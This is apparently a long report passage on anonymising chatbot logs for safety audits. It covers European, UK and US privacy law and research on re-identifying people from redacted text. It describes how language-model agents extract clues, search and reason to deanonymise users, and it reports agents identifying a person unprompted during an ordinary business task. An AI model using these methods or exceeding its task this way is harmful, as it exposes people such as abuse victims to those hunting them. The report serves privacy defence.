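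The draft contains three criteria for anonymity. "No record isolation" means that the data contains no unique combination of details about one person. "No linkage" means that nobody can match a record to one about the same person in another dataset. "No inference" means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

A conclusion is meaningful in this sense if it could affect the person's rights or interests and depends on the data about that person. Suppose an audit finds that most people who report violence by a partner also worry about their phones. A reader might guess that this is true of Joanne, but the guess would be just as good if her log had never been in the audit. The Board suggests checking whether a conclusion depends on a person's data by producing the results with and without that person's record. If both versions support the same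 conclusion, it doesn't depend on that person's data.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails any of them, the auditor has to investigate further, including by checking whether someone could use an isolated record to single out a person. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero.

An auditor can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, the auditor ignores differences in what people know and can access, and counts the data as personal if anyone could in theory identify someone from it. Under the contextual approach, the auditor works out who might obtain the data and what each of them could reasonably do with it, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The Board's list of people to consider includes partners, neighbours, rogue employees and criminals. The simplified approach can lead an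 auditor to protect data that is already anonymous. The contextual approach is more precise, but an auditor who overlooks a person who could identify someone may wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous.

The Board also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify the people in a dataset. It gives little weight to contracts that forbid re-identification, because the parties can change or ignore them. The Board may be less strict in practice. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the Board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for Google search data that it described as highly unique.

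### Three versions of a conversation

The results below use the simplified approach. The deployer has redacted Joanne's and Craig's names, the email address and the town from the transcript.

| Version | No record isolation | No linkage | No inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Redacted transcript | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| Table of large counts | Passes | Passes | Usually passes |

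The full transcript is not anonymous, since it contains Joanne's name. The redacted one keeps the combination of job and family details that points to her, and someone could match it to a school website or a local news story. A colleague who recognised her would learn that her husband had pinned her against a wall.

Under the contextual approach, the redacted transcript might count as anonymous if a university team kept it on a secure system and nobody on the team knew the family. The EDPB gives the example of a research institute that holds a table of medical data under strong security. The institute decides that even after a leak, the data is extremely unlikely to reach people who know the patients, so it leaves those people out of its assessment. But the table lists only each patient's sex, year of birth, partial postcode and diagnosis, whereas Joanne's transcript contains a story that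 a stranger could investigate. The EDPB expects AI agents to make such searches faster and cheaper.

One identifiable person can also make a whole collection count as personal data. If a team has 10,000 redacted transcripts and only Joanne's is traceable, the Board would expect the team to treat the entire set as personal data unless it handles hers separately. A program that redacts 99.9% of transcripts perfectly would therefore still leave the team with personal data.

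Privacy law also protects people mentioned in a conversation, such as Craig and the boy. In a May 2026 letter about sharing Google's search logs with competitors, the Board's chair, Talus (2026), noted that anonymisation under that scheme concerns only the person who typed the search. The GDPR still protects anyone else whose personal data appears in the logs. Talus cautioned that the Board's comments might not apply to other cases, but chat logs raise the same problem because users often write about other people.

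A count such as 240 missed warnings in 400 conversations is much safer, though tables can still reveal facts about individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes a total salary of €550,000 for its six engineers. An internal report gives €480,000 for the five on one team, so anyone with both figures knows that the sixth earns €70,000. A deployer could make the same mistake by publishing one count for a whole county and another that leaves out Harlow Falls. A table can also expose everyone in a small group without any subtraction, for example by showing that all four of the town's fourth-grade teachers had reported violence at home.

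### What may change in Europe

The EDPB consulted the public on its draft anonymisation guidelines from 8 July to 30 October 2026 and had not issued a final version by early December. The final version may take a while, since the Board needed a year to finalise its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) and just over two years for its guidelines on legitimate interest. In *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the law firm Stephenson Harwood considers the draft stricter than many organisations' current practice, particularly on contractors and contracts.

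Legislators could also change the law the Board is interpreting. The Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of amendments to EU digital law, would have written parts of the SRB ruling into the definition of personal data, which the Board opposed. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the national governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. They must still negotiate with the European Parliament.

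The same negotiations will settle the GDPR's definition of scientific research. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, from 27 November, asks legislators to define research by its nature and methods, regardless of its expected practical use. Such a definition would help a deployer whose rigorous audit also improves a product.

### The UK's motivated intruder test

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published anonymisation guidance in March 2025 that recommends a "motivated intruder" test. The auditor imagines someone who wants to identify a person in the data but has no prior knowledge of them. This intruder is assumed to be reasonably competent and able to search the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The intruder is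 assumed not to have specialist hacking skills or commit burglary.

An auditor can run this test by giving a few redacted transcripts to a colleague and seeing whom the colleague can identify. Because the test assumes a motive, auditors don't have to argue about whether anyone would have one. But Craig would recognise Joanne's transcript in seconds, even if a stranger gave up after a day. Auditors of conversations about abuse therefore need to consider family and friends separately.

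### When US health privacy law covers a chatbot

HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, covers health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, healthcare providers that bill electronically, and their "business associates", companies that handle patient information for them. Whether HIPAA applies to a conversation depends on who offers the chatbot, however sensitive the subject. If a hospital gives its patients a chatbot, HIPAA protects what they type, and the technology company that runs it for the hospital is a business associate. If a patient types the same things into the consumer version of ChatGPT, HIPAA generally doesn't apply. HIPAA also doesn't cover the copy of hospital records that a patient uploads to a consumer chatbot.

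Hospitals covered by HIPAA can use patient information without the patient's permission for audits meant to assess and improve the quality of care, provided that the main purpose is not to produce generalisable knowledge. Research usually requires the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. The Common Rule makes a similar distinction between research and product improvement.

A stricter federal rule, 42 CFR Part 2, protects addiction treatment records. It applies to programmes that present themselves as providing diagnosis, treatment or referral for substance use and that receive federal assistance. Such assistance includes Medicare payments and tax-exempt status, so the rule covers most American addiction clinics. If a methadone clinic offered its patients a chatbot, Part 2 would probably protect their conversations and limit what the clinic could give to outside auditors.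 Someone who tells a consumer chatbot about a relapse does not have this protection, even if the clinic's records contain the same facts.

### HIPAA's two routes to de-identification

HIPAA stops applying to data once an organisation has de-identified it by one of two methods. One method, Safe Harbor, requires the organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses, IP addresses, exact dates and most locations smaller than a state. It must remove these identifiers for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.

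If a hospital's chatbot had received Joanne's message, software that followed the list would delete both names and Harlow Falls. It would probably leave her age, her job, the wrestling and the boy's deafness, because the list doesn't mention them. A careful reviewer might object that together these details are a unique identifying characteristic, which the list does cover. HHS guidance gives a similar warning about a record that lists a patient's occupation as former president of the state university. But software processing thousands of transcripts is unlikely to notice such a combination.

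Under Expert Determination, a qualified person decides that the risk of identification by an anticipated recipient is very small, and documents the analysis. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small". The expert can consider combinations of details and who will have access to the data, so this method is closer to the EDPB's contextual approach. It can preserve more of what an auditor needs.

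Neither method suits long conversations well. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson argues that Safe Harbor often removes the context a suicide detector has to learn from. Expert Determination can keep that context, but language models may then identify people from distinctive patterns in their writing.

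Under the EDPB's draft, organisations should not describe data as "de-identified" if the people in it are still identifiable. A company that correctly calls a transcript "de-identified" under HIPAA could therefore mislead people by using the same word for it in Europe.

### State health privacy laws

Some states have extended protection to health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, applies to information that a company can reasonably link to a consumer and that reveals the person's physical or mental health. A company needs consent to collect such data and separate consent to share it, unless the collection or sharing is necessary for a product or service that the consumer requested. Consumers can sue over violations.

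Detecting danger while someone is chatting is arguably part of the service they requested, but it is harder to argue that their request also covers an audit of the conversation months later.

The Washington law also covers health information that a company infers. If a classifier labels a conversation "possible suicidal intent", the label itself can be health data, even if the user never mentioned suicide. Hanson notes that Connecticut's privacy law restricts inferred health data too. An auditor who labels a million conversations to find the dangerous ones may create a large new set of protected records.

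Washington exempts de-identified data, but its definition differs from Safe Harbor's and requires more than deleting a list of identifiers. The company must take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from linking the data to a consumer, promise publicly not to re-identify it, and bind recipients by contract.

### The duty to detect and the duty to minimise

Other state laws push deployers to learn more about their users. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, defined broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. This definition probably includes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, although the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal ideation and publish it. They will also send annual referral counts to the state's Office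 of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Hanson reports that nearly a dozen states have recently enacted laws requiring detection protocols. Several also require "evidence-based" methods, but Hanson knows of no highly accurate and scalable way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings. Connecticut's law refers instead to clinical best practices, which may be just as ambiguous. Oregon's law also covers intent to self-harm, which an operator may have to infer from indirect signs.

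Detection is weakest when users are vague. Hanson describes a test in which someone told a chatbot they had been wondering about death lately, with no method or time in mind. The chatbot treated the message as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

Under the principle of data minimisation, which is explicit in the GDPR and appears in many state laws, an organisation should collect and keep no more personal data than its purpose requires. Hanson argues that detecting suicide risk requires operators to analyse conversations heavily and retain sensitive health data, which conflicts with this principle.

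The conflict is real, but Hanson overstates how much detection and reporting contribute to it. A chatbot can detect danger during a conversation, show a hotline number and add one to a counter. The operator can then send California the total without keeping the message. Proving that the detector works is harder, because someone has to check the conversations it did not flag. Suppose one in every 1,000 unflagged conversations contains a missed disclosure. To find 100 of them, an auditor would need to examine about 100,000 conversations, of which about 99,900 would come from people who had disclosed nothing of the kind.

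European regulators have faced a similar conflict over child safety. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to protect minors. The EDPB accepts that this duty can justify using personal data if the platform can show that the use is necessary and proportionate. The Board adds that platforms should not permanently store a user's estimated age on the basis of this duty alone. American legislators could similarly let operators look for suicide risk without keeping a lasting record of everyone they assessed.

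Requiring consent would make detectors harder to test. Hanson cites a Vermont bill, H 814, as an example of laws that require revocable consent for sensitive data, which could distort the remaining sample much as opt-in does. Hanson asks policymakers to clarify safe harbours, legal protections for operators that try to balance safety against privacy. A useful safe harbour would let an operator keep a limited sample of unflagged conversations until a fixed deletion date, solely to test its detector.

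## How a conversation without a name is traced to a person

Whether a redacted conversation counts as anonymous depends on how easily someone could work out who wrote it. Researchers measure this by attempting re-identification, or linking a record without a name to the person it is about. For decades they worked mainly from tables and lists, but language models now let them re-identify people from ordinary writing, including interviews and chatbot conversations.

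### From birth dates to film ratings

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that a five-digit ZIP code, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of the subject with this result.

Some rough arithmetic shows why the figure is so high. Suppose 8,000 people live in Joanne's ZIP code and half are women. Someone who knows her ZIP code and sex has 4,000 candidates. An 80-year span contains about 29,000 dates of birth, so the expected number of other women who share hers is only 0.14, and the chance that none of them does is about 87%. The match with Sweeney's figure is partly luck, since real ZIP codes vary widely in size.

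In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' search histories with numbers in place of names. Journalists soon identified one user, Thelma Arnold, partly from searches about her neighbourhood. The same year, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of films per person was enough to match film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on the film website IMDb.

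These attacks took skill and patience. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated both with AI agents, which are language models that can plan a task, run searches and use other software. For the Netflix test, they gave each agent the records of 1,000 users and an imprecise account of a few ratings by one of them. With only two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method, while Claude 4.5 did no better than the original method. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the original method were each right about 99% of the time.

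For the AOL test, the researchers chose 40 search histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and excluded people who had searched for their own names. An agent with web access proposed identities that the researchers could corroborate in 10 cases. Nobody knows who wrote the other 30 histories, and the researchers had picked histories that looked promising, so one in four is not the rate at which AOL users in general could be identified.

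### How a candidate set shrinks

Quasi-identifiers such as age and job can together identify someone without a name, because each one rules out most of the people who matched the previous ones. Suppose a deployer has deleted the names and the town from Joanne's message but kept the rest. The shares in this table are invented, but plausible enough to show what happens.

| Detail | Assumed share | Women who fit |
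|---|---|---|
| Teaches fourth grade in the United States | | 100,000 |
| Is 41 | 1 in 40 | 2,500 |
| Has a nine-year-old son | 1 in 20 | 125 |
| The son is deaf | 1 in 500 | 0.25 |
| Her husband coaches high school wrestling | 1 in 200 | 0.00125 |

The last figure is the expected number of women who fit by chance. Joanne does fit, so the chance that a second woman also fits is about 1 in 800. The calculation treats the details as independent, which they aren't. Teachers may well marry coaches more often than other people. But even if ten times as many of their husbands coached wrestling, the chance of a second match would be only about 1 in 80. Removing the town did very little to hide her identity, because the rest of the message already describes only one woman in the country.

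Being the only person who fits the description doesn't make her easy to find. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives two conditions for re-identification through quasi-identifiers: the combination must be unique in the population, and the intruder must know that it belongs to the target. No public register records the hearing of teachers' sons, so a stranger would have to assemble the facts from a school's staff page, a report on a wrestling meet and perhaps a local newspaper story about the boy.

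Sampling offers some protection. If an audit takes one conversation in a hundred, nobody can assume that it includes Joanne's, and someone who finds only one 41-year-old teacher in the sample can't rule out others outside it. Sampling doesn't help once the details are unique in the country, as Joanne's are.

Redaction rules often fail because they test each detail separately. Sánchez and colleagues found this fault in the measures that the European Commission set in July 2026 for sharing Google search data with competitors. The measures remove account details, exact times, and any search containing a name, number or other word that fewer than 50 signed-in users had searched for in the previous 13 months. A common first name and a common surname each pass this test, even if only one person has both.

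In six months of Irish search data filtered in this way, 18% of the queries were unique. When the researchers added the rough location, device type, language and day, 44% of the records were unique. Simple text searches of the Irish and Spanish data found thousands of queries in which people had typed their own full names, and the researchers identified dozens of private individuals. Google's parent company, Alphabet, supplied the data and had an interest in the result, since the Commission had rejected Alphabet's stricter proposal.

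Alphabet had wanted to release a record only if it was one of at least five identical records, an approach called k-anonymity. This works for short searches that many people make, but hardly any two conversations about a violent husband use the same words, so the rule would exclude nearly every conversation an auditor wanted to read.

### How language models search free text

Older attacks needed data in columns, such as ratings or postcodes. To use a forum post or a conversation, somebody had to read it, note the clues and look them up, which could take hours for each person. Lermen and colleagues describe how language models automate the work in four steps:

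- **Extract.** A model reads everything a person wrote and summarises the revealing parts, such as jobs, places, interests and habits of style.
- **Search.** Software turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieves the nearest profiles from a large collection.
- **Reason.** A more capable model compares the shortlisted profiles with the summary and chooses one, or none.
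- **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match, so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

The researchers measured recall, the share of people the attack correctly identified, and precision, the share of its guesses that were right. An attacker can raise precision by guessing only when very confident, but this lowers recall.

In the largest test on real names, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They first removed names and links from the forum accounts. The system found 45.1% of the people, with 99% of its guesses correct. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%, and the embedding search without the reasoning step found 4.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from the reasoning step, in which a model compares the candidates.

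Enlarging the pool of accounts made people only somewhat harder to identify. When the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%. The researchers extrapolate to about 45% for a million accounts, though no one has run that test.

In another test, an AI agent searched the open web instead of a fixed pool. From descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, it correctly named 226, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At that price, a person with no special skill could investigate everyone in a small leaked dataset.

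The researchers knew the right answers because all of the Hacker News users in these tests had once linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. People who do that probably write more freely about themselves than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may therefore be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should apply better to such anonymous users, because an attacker can decline to guess.

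People are also easier to identify when they write more. In a separate test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who talks to a chatbot for months reveals far more than ten details about themselves.

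### Interviews and real chatbot logs

In December 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published partly redacted transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which its AI had asked professionals how they used AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. An agent with web search linked six of them to a particular publication, in about four minutes and for less than $0.50 each. Some of the publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Others narrowed the possibilities to a group of co-authors.

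Several scientists could not be identified from their first answers. They revealed the details that together pointed to one project when the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions. Chatbots also ask follow-up questions, and a good response to a disclosure of abuse would often begin with them.

Li told Anthropic about the results within a day of the release and suggested taking the data down. The company replied that participants had consented to having their raw transcripts published, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the script for the largest group of interviewees included an assurance that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted to doubts about their own technical skills.

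Other teams got similar results from the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that they had identified nine, with two wrong guesses. Ko and colleagues also identified six. Wen and Li (*AGENTDOXX*, 2026) went through all 1,250 transcripts and counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. They found 43 matches, or 3.4%, with a higher rate among the scientists than in the other groups. None of these teams could confirm its matches with the interviewees, and an agent can make the same mistake in three runs. Still, 3.4% is a more useful guide to the risk for ordinary professionals than the higher rates for people chosen because they had left traces that could identify them.

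Ko and colleagues had more reliable ground truth for a small set of ChatGPT conversations. They started with 1,916 chats from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users, and selected 30 that touched on private matters. They replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders, then gave all 30 chats to an agent with web access. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining a rough location, an affiliation, a research topic and the timing of events mentioned in different chats. From the rest of the material, it could only narrow the search to broad groups.

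One successful identification among a dozen researchers, whose careers are on public record, is no basis for estimating how often other people would be identified. But the person was identified by combining details from several chats, none of which was enough alone. An audit that follows users over several months to see whether a poor response drove them away combines their details in the same way.

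An AI system can also identify people without being asked. In another of Ko and colleagues' experiments, agents received two small tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, and exactly one person appeared in both. The user asked an ordinary business question. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. Adding a privacy instruction cut Claude's average identification rate from 77% to 7% and lowered its success at the business task only from 97% to 92%.

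Each table held ten people, and the researchers had designed the tables to overlap, so real audits would produce such links far less often. A deployer that uses agents to analyse conversations should still deny the agents access to customer records, and should give them web access only if the audit requires it.

### Redaction and rewriting

Most organisations that share text protect it with software that finds and masks names, places, dates and similar items. Microsoft's free tool Presidio is a common choice. Researchers need to know who wrote each text to test such software properly, but they rarely know this for real conversations.

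Wen and Li got around this by creating 822 interviews. They chose real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names, collected facts about them from linked web pages, and had a language model write an interview that each might have given about using AI at work. They then removed the direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these transcripts from Anthropic's real ones. The best attacking models named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Three models whose weights anyone can download did so in 15% to 28% of cases without searching the web, relying on what they had learned in training.

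The researchers tried several defences on 143 of the transcripts. They chose only transcripts that at least one of 12 model set-ups had already solved, so the success rate before any defence was applied is high by design.

| Treatment of the transcript | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| No further treatment | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names and similar items | 62.0% |
| Presidio masks them, then a model paraphrases the text | 45.9% |
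| A model trained on earlier attacks picks passages to delete | 35.1% |
| A model replaces true details with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking did little to prevent identification. After masking, at least one of the 12 set-ups could still identify 85.3% of the people. The clues were in ordinary phrases that contain few names to mask, such as a description of someone's role next to a project and a length of time. Joanne's message has the same problem, since "he's deaf" contains no name.

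False details worked better and stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 transcripts. Some of the stronger models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the text, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. In an audit of abuse, changing the boy's deafness to asthma would also make a reviewer misjudge whether the chatbot's safety advice suited him, and the altered details might fit another family. In the main experiment, when a model's search found the right person but the model did not choose them, it named a wrong person 82% of the time.

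Wen and Li also told the attacking models not to identify anyone. The average fell to 21.6%, lower than for any treatment of the text. The instruction offers no protection against outsiders, who would leave it out, but it could restrain a deployer's own AI tools. However, in 37% of the cases where a model declined to give a name, its searches had already retrieved the right one, so the name would still be in the tool's records.

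Rewriting can protect a person much better if it targets the details that could identify them in particular. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a system called AURA, which first uses a model with web search to find those details in a transcript. It then masks those passages, writes several possible replacements, and keeps the version that reveals least about who the person is. The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews, all of which an agent had already traced to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors.

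After Presidio had masked these 53 transcripts, three attacking models could still identify between 26 and 40 of them. An earlier rewriting system left 10 to 12 identifiable, and AURA left 0 to 7. Limiting AURA to a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age, occupation and income, raised its range to between 3 and 14. AURA's improvement came largely from looking for unusual details that no standard list contains.

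A single request to a language model to anonymise the text left 11 to 18 people identifiable when the instruction was brief, and 23 to 33 when it was long and specified what to change and what to preserve. The longer instruction probably led the model to preserve too much. A deployer that writes a detailed instruction and trusts the output could therefore end up with worse protection than one that writes a brief instruction.

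AURA lost about a quarter of the detail that the researchers wanted to keep, while Presidio lost less than 5%. AURA also doesn't guarantee anonymity, and a stronger attacker may find clues that all three test models missed. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini (released in April 2025) identified 42% of the people in Wen and Li's 143 transcripts before further treatment, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95%. A deployer that tests its redaction once and keeps the data for years is relying on a result that goes out of date quickly.

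The evidence is also narrow, despite the number of papers. Tianshi Li wrote or co-wrote three of them, and five used the same set of Anthropic interviews. The people in these tests are mostly scientists, writers, company founders and other public figures. Counting only confident guesses, Wen and Li's attackers found about half of the professors and 6% of the actors, perhaps because a professor's research is distinctive and well indexed while many actors share the same credits. None of the researchers selected people who were writing about abuse, addiction or suicide. As a schoolteacher in a small town, Joanne has less of a public record than a professor, so a stranger would probably find her harder to trace than these rates imply.

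### Linking a conversation to an existing account

The deployer's own staff don't need the public internet to trace a user, because the company already holds conversations with names attached. If it keeps the originals, an analyst can search them for an unusual phrase from a redacted transcript. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) notes that this takes minimal technical skill. Deleting the original conversation, or locking it away from the audit team, prevents this search but leaves all of the user's other conversations available for comparison.

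*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a chatbot company can identify people who send their questions through a go-between service that withholds their account details. The company sees the text but not who sent it, and may hold earlier conversations from the same person under their real name. An analyst with a set of audit transcripts and access to the account archive is in the same position.

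The PromptAnonBench test uses two collections of real conversations. WildChat contains general chats with OpenAI's models, and the researchers kept 172,509 of them from 25,357 users. SWE-Chat contains exchanges between programmers and AI coding tools, and they kept 3,989 from 146 users. They used only what the users had typed, a median of 45 words per conversation in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat. Both collections had already gone through software that removes personal information.

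The researchers treated the most recent quarter of each collection as nameless and the older conversations as belonging to known accounts. Software turned every conversation into an embedding, matched each nameless one to the known conversation closest in meaning, and predicted that the same person had written both. If no match stood out, it labeled the author unknown. This method is far simpler than an agent that searches the web, and it takes little enough computation to run on a whole archive.

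The researchers counted a known user as identified if the software correctly linked at least one of their nameless conversations to them. They set the confidence threshold so that the software wrongly matched no more than 10% of the people who had no earlier conversations on file. For SWE-Chat, the embedding methods identified 50% to 75% of known users when the older conversations ran up to the start of the nameless ones. Random guessing never identified more than 5%. For WildChat, the embedding methods identified up to about 10%, and guessing identified 1% or less.

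The difference is probably because programmers return to the same project day after day, and because SWE-Chat has about four times as many conversations per user and far fewer users to confuse with one another. The SWE-Chat result is also less certain, since the test included only about 30 known users, so each one moves the figure by roughly three percentage points. WildChat looks more like general consumer chatbot traffic, so its 10% is the better starting point for an audit.

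At that rate, a match is weak evidence by itself. If an audit included 1,000 people with earlier conversations on file and 1,000 new users, the software would correctly identify about 100 of the people with earlier conversations, but it could also wrongly match up to 100 of the new users to other people's accounts. An analyst could settle many of these cases by reading both conversations. If Joanne had once asked the chatbot for a lesson on fractions and, another time, about hearing aids for a nine-year-old, the analyst could settle her case at a glance.

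Older records were less useful because people's interests and the mix of users change. Having more of them did not necessarily help, since it also added more people to choose from. Longer conversations were generally easier to link. Even without any named accounts, the software grouped conversations by author much better than simple baselines did. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored roughly 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, while the baselines scored 0.1 to 0.3. An auditor may therefore be wrong to assume that transcripts can't be linked to each other, and having a group of transcripts by one person allowed Ko and colleagues' agent to name that person.

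Pham and colleagues then rewrote the nameless conversations to test whether this would protect people. One tool, StyleRemix, pushed every text towards the same formal style. Another, from the go-between service OpenAnonymity, replaced names, employers, places and projects with placeholders and smoothed out slang, emoji and catchphrases. The researchers' own method added a passage meant to mislead the embedding software about the subject of the conversation. None of the three substantially lowered the share of users identified in either collection. The added passage did make it harder to group conversations by author, but anyone who looked for it could remove it.

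Rewriting fails here partly because tracing just one conversation to a user is enough to identify them. Suppose a tool hides a conversation's author 90% of the time, and a user has seven conversations in the audit. If each attempt is independent, the chance that all seven stay hidden is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so more than half of such users would be identified. A deployer can reduce this risk by taking only one conversation from each user, but then it can't study how the chatbot treats someone over time.

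Conversations can also still be linked after OpenAnonymity rewrites them because their subject matter survives. A language model that compared the originals with the rewritten versions rated how much of the meaning remained at about 4.8 out of 5. Embeddings compare meaning, so the meaning that keeps a text useful to an auditor can also be used for linking.

The WildChat figures are approximate because the researchers had no account names and treated each combination of a disguised internet address and browser settings as one user. Someone who switched from a laptop to a phone counted as two users, so a correct link between the two was scored as a mistake. The researchers reason that this can only have made the attack look weaker. They don't discuss the opposite error, in which a couple who shared a computer would have counted as one user. They also left out conversations that WildChat's makers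 had classed as toxic, which may have removed some about violence or self-harm.

Deployers can do more about this risk than about the risk from strangers on the internet. The people who read audit transcripts and the people who run the account archive don't need access to each other's data. If the deployer keeps the two datasets separate and logs every search, the analyst in PromptAnonBench's scenario can't compare them.

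### The reader who already knows the family

Craig doesn't need any of these methods, because he starts with Joanne and only has to decide whether the conversation is hers, while a stranger has to narrow 100,000 teachers to one. He knows her age, her job, their son and what happened in the kitchen.

Most rewriting fails because of that last fact. Suppose a system changed the transcript so that a woman in her forties who works with children describes a husband involved in sport and a son with a disability. A stranger could not identify her from that. But if the text still says that he pinned her against the kitchen wall while the boy watched, Craig would recognise it at once. To prevent this, the software would have to remove or change the account of the violence, which the auditor needs to judge the chatbot's response.

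Some researchers have begun to build this kind of knowledge into their tests. *DP-IPI* (2026), a study of clinical notes, uses a language model to write a biography of 50 to 100 words for each patient, with details such as work, family, habits, scars and recent events like an accident. It then uses the biographies to train a simulated adversary, which stands in for someone who knows the patient's life but hasn't seen the medical record. Xin (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, found that knowing a person's social routine, one of dozens of ordinary things a partner knows, could help reveal their age or history of substance use from text that software had already cleaned.

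Craig may know even more than these tests assume, because he goes through Joanne's phone. If he has seen part of the conversation there, and the deployer ever publishes redacted transcripts, he could find hers by searching for a phrase he remembers her writing.

He might also mistake another woman's redacted transcript for Joanne's. Many women describe a husband who searches their phone, and a man who is already suspicious may not need all the details to fit. His mistake could put Joanne in danger even if her own transcript had never been in the audit. Accuracy scores in re-identification studies don't measure this harm, because they count a wrong match as a failure by the attacker.

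Tests based on public information, such as the UK's motivated intruder test, can understate the risk because they leave out what a partner knows. A better test would give testers a page of facts that a husband would know and 50 redacted transcripts, then have them identify which transcript, if any, is his wife's. The deployer could run it with volunteers or invented families, so that nobody has to approach a real abuser. If testers regularly pick the right transcript, it isn't safe to release, even if public information wouldn't identify the wife.

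People like Joanne are protected mainly because most of their acquaintances will never see an audit transcript. That protection depends on who can open the files. A contractor who hires reviewers across the country might eventually hire a parent from her school, and a leak would let anyone read the text. But Craig would most likely see it in a public report, after someone on the audit team chose a striking passage, removed the names and quoted it. An author who needs an example can invent one, as long as it is labeled as invented, and take only the counts from real conversations.

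## Aggregate analysis by language models

An auditor who never sees a user's words can't quote them in a report that someone the user knows might read. Deployers can have a language model read the conversations, then show people only counts or short descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic has a tool for this called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, and in 2026 it let outside researchers design studies with the tool for the first time (Anthropic, 2026).

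### From a conversation to a cluster

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, which begins with a random sample of conversations. If the analyst wants only conversations on one subject, a model first answers a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether the user mentions violence by a partner, and the tool discards those where the answer is no.

Claude then answers a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about every remaining conversation. Some facets are multiple-choice, such as whether the chatbot warned that someone else might read the chat, and software tallies the answers. Claude answers the others in up to two sentences of its own and is instructed to leave out phone numbers, email addresses and all proper nouns, including the names of people and places. Joanne's message might become "The user asked what to do about a violent partner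 who searches her phone."

This step removes most of the detail, because the rest of the analysis uses only the answers. But Claude may not follow the instruction, and even if it does, its answers may still identify the user, because most of the details that single out Joanne contain no proper nouns.

Next, software converts each open answer into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves every centre to the average position of its answers, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Joanne's answer would probably join others about violent partners. Clustering protects her because the output describes only the group. But k-means assigns every answer to a cluster, so an unusual one can end up in a cluster it only loosely resembles.

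The tool then drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, so that it doesn't publish a description of one person's rare problem. This also hides the chatbot's rare failures from the auditor. Tamkin and colleagues accept that the tool is not useful for finding a single extreme case.

For each surviving cluster, a more capable model reads 50 randomly chosen answers from the cluster and 50 similar answers from outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description. Tamkin and colleagues write that they again instruct the model to leave out private information, but the prompt they print for this step contains no such instruction. They do ask for a name that reflects most of the answers rather than one or two, which should help to keep out one person's details. They also ask the model to be as descriptive as possible, which could lead it to include those details.

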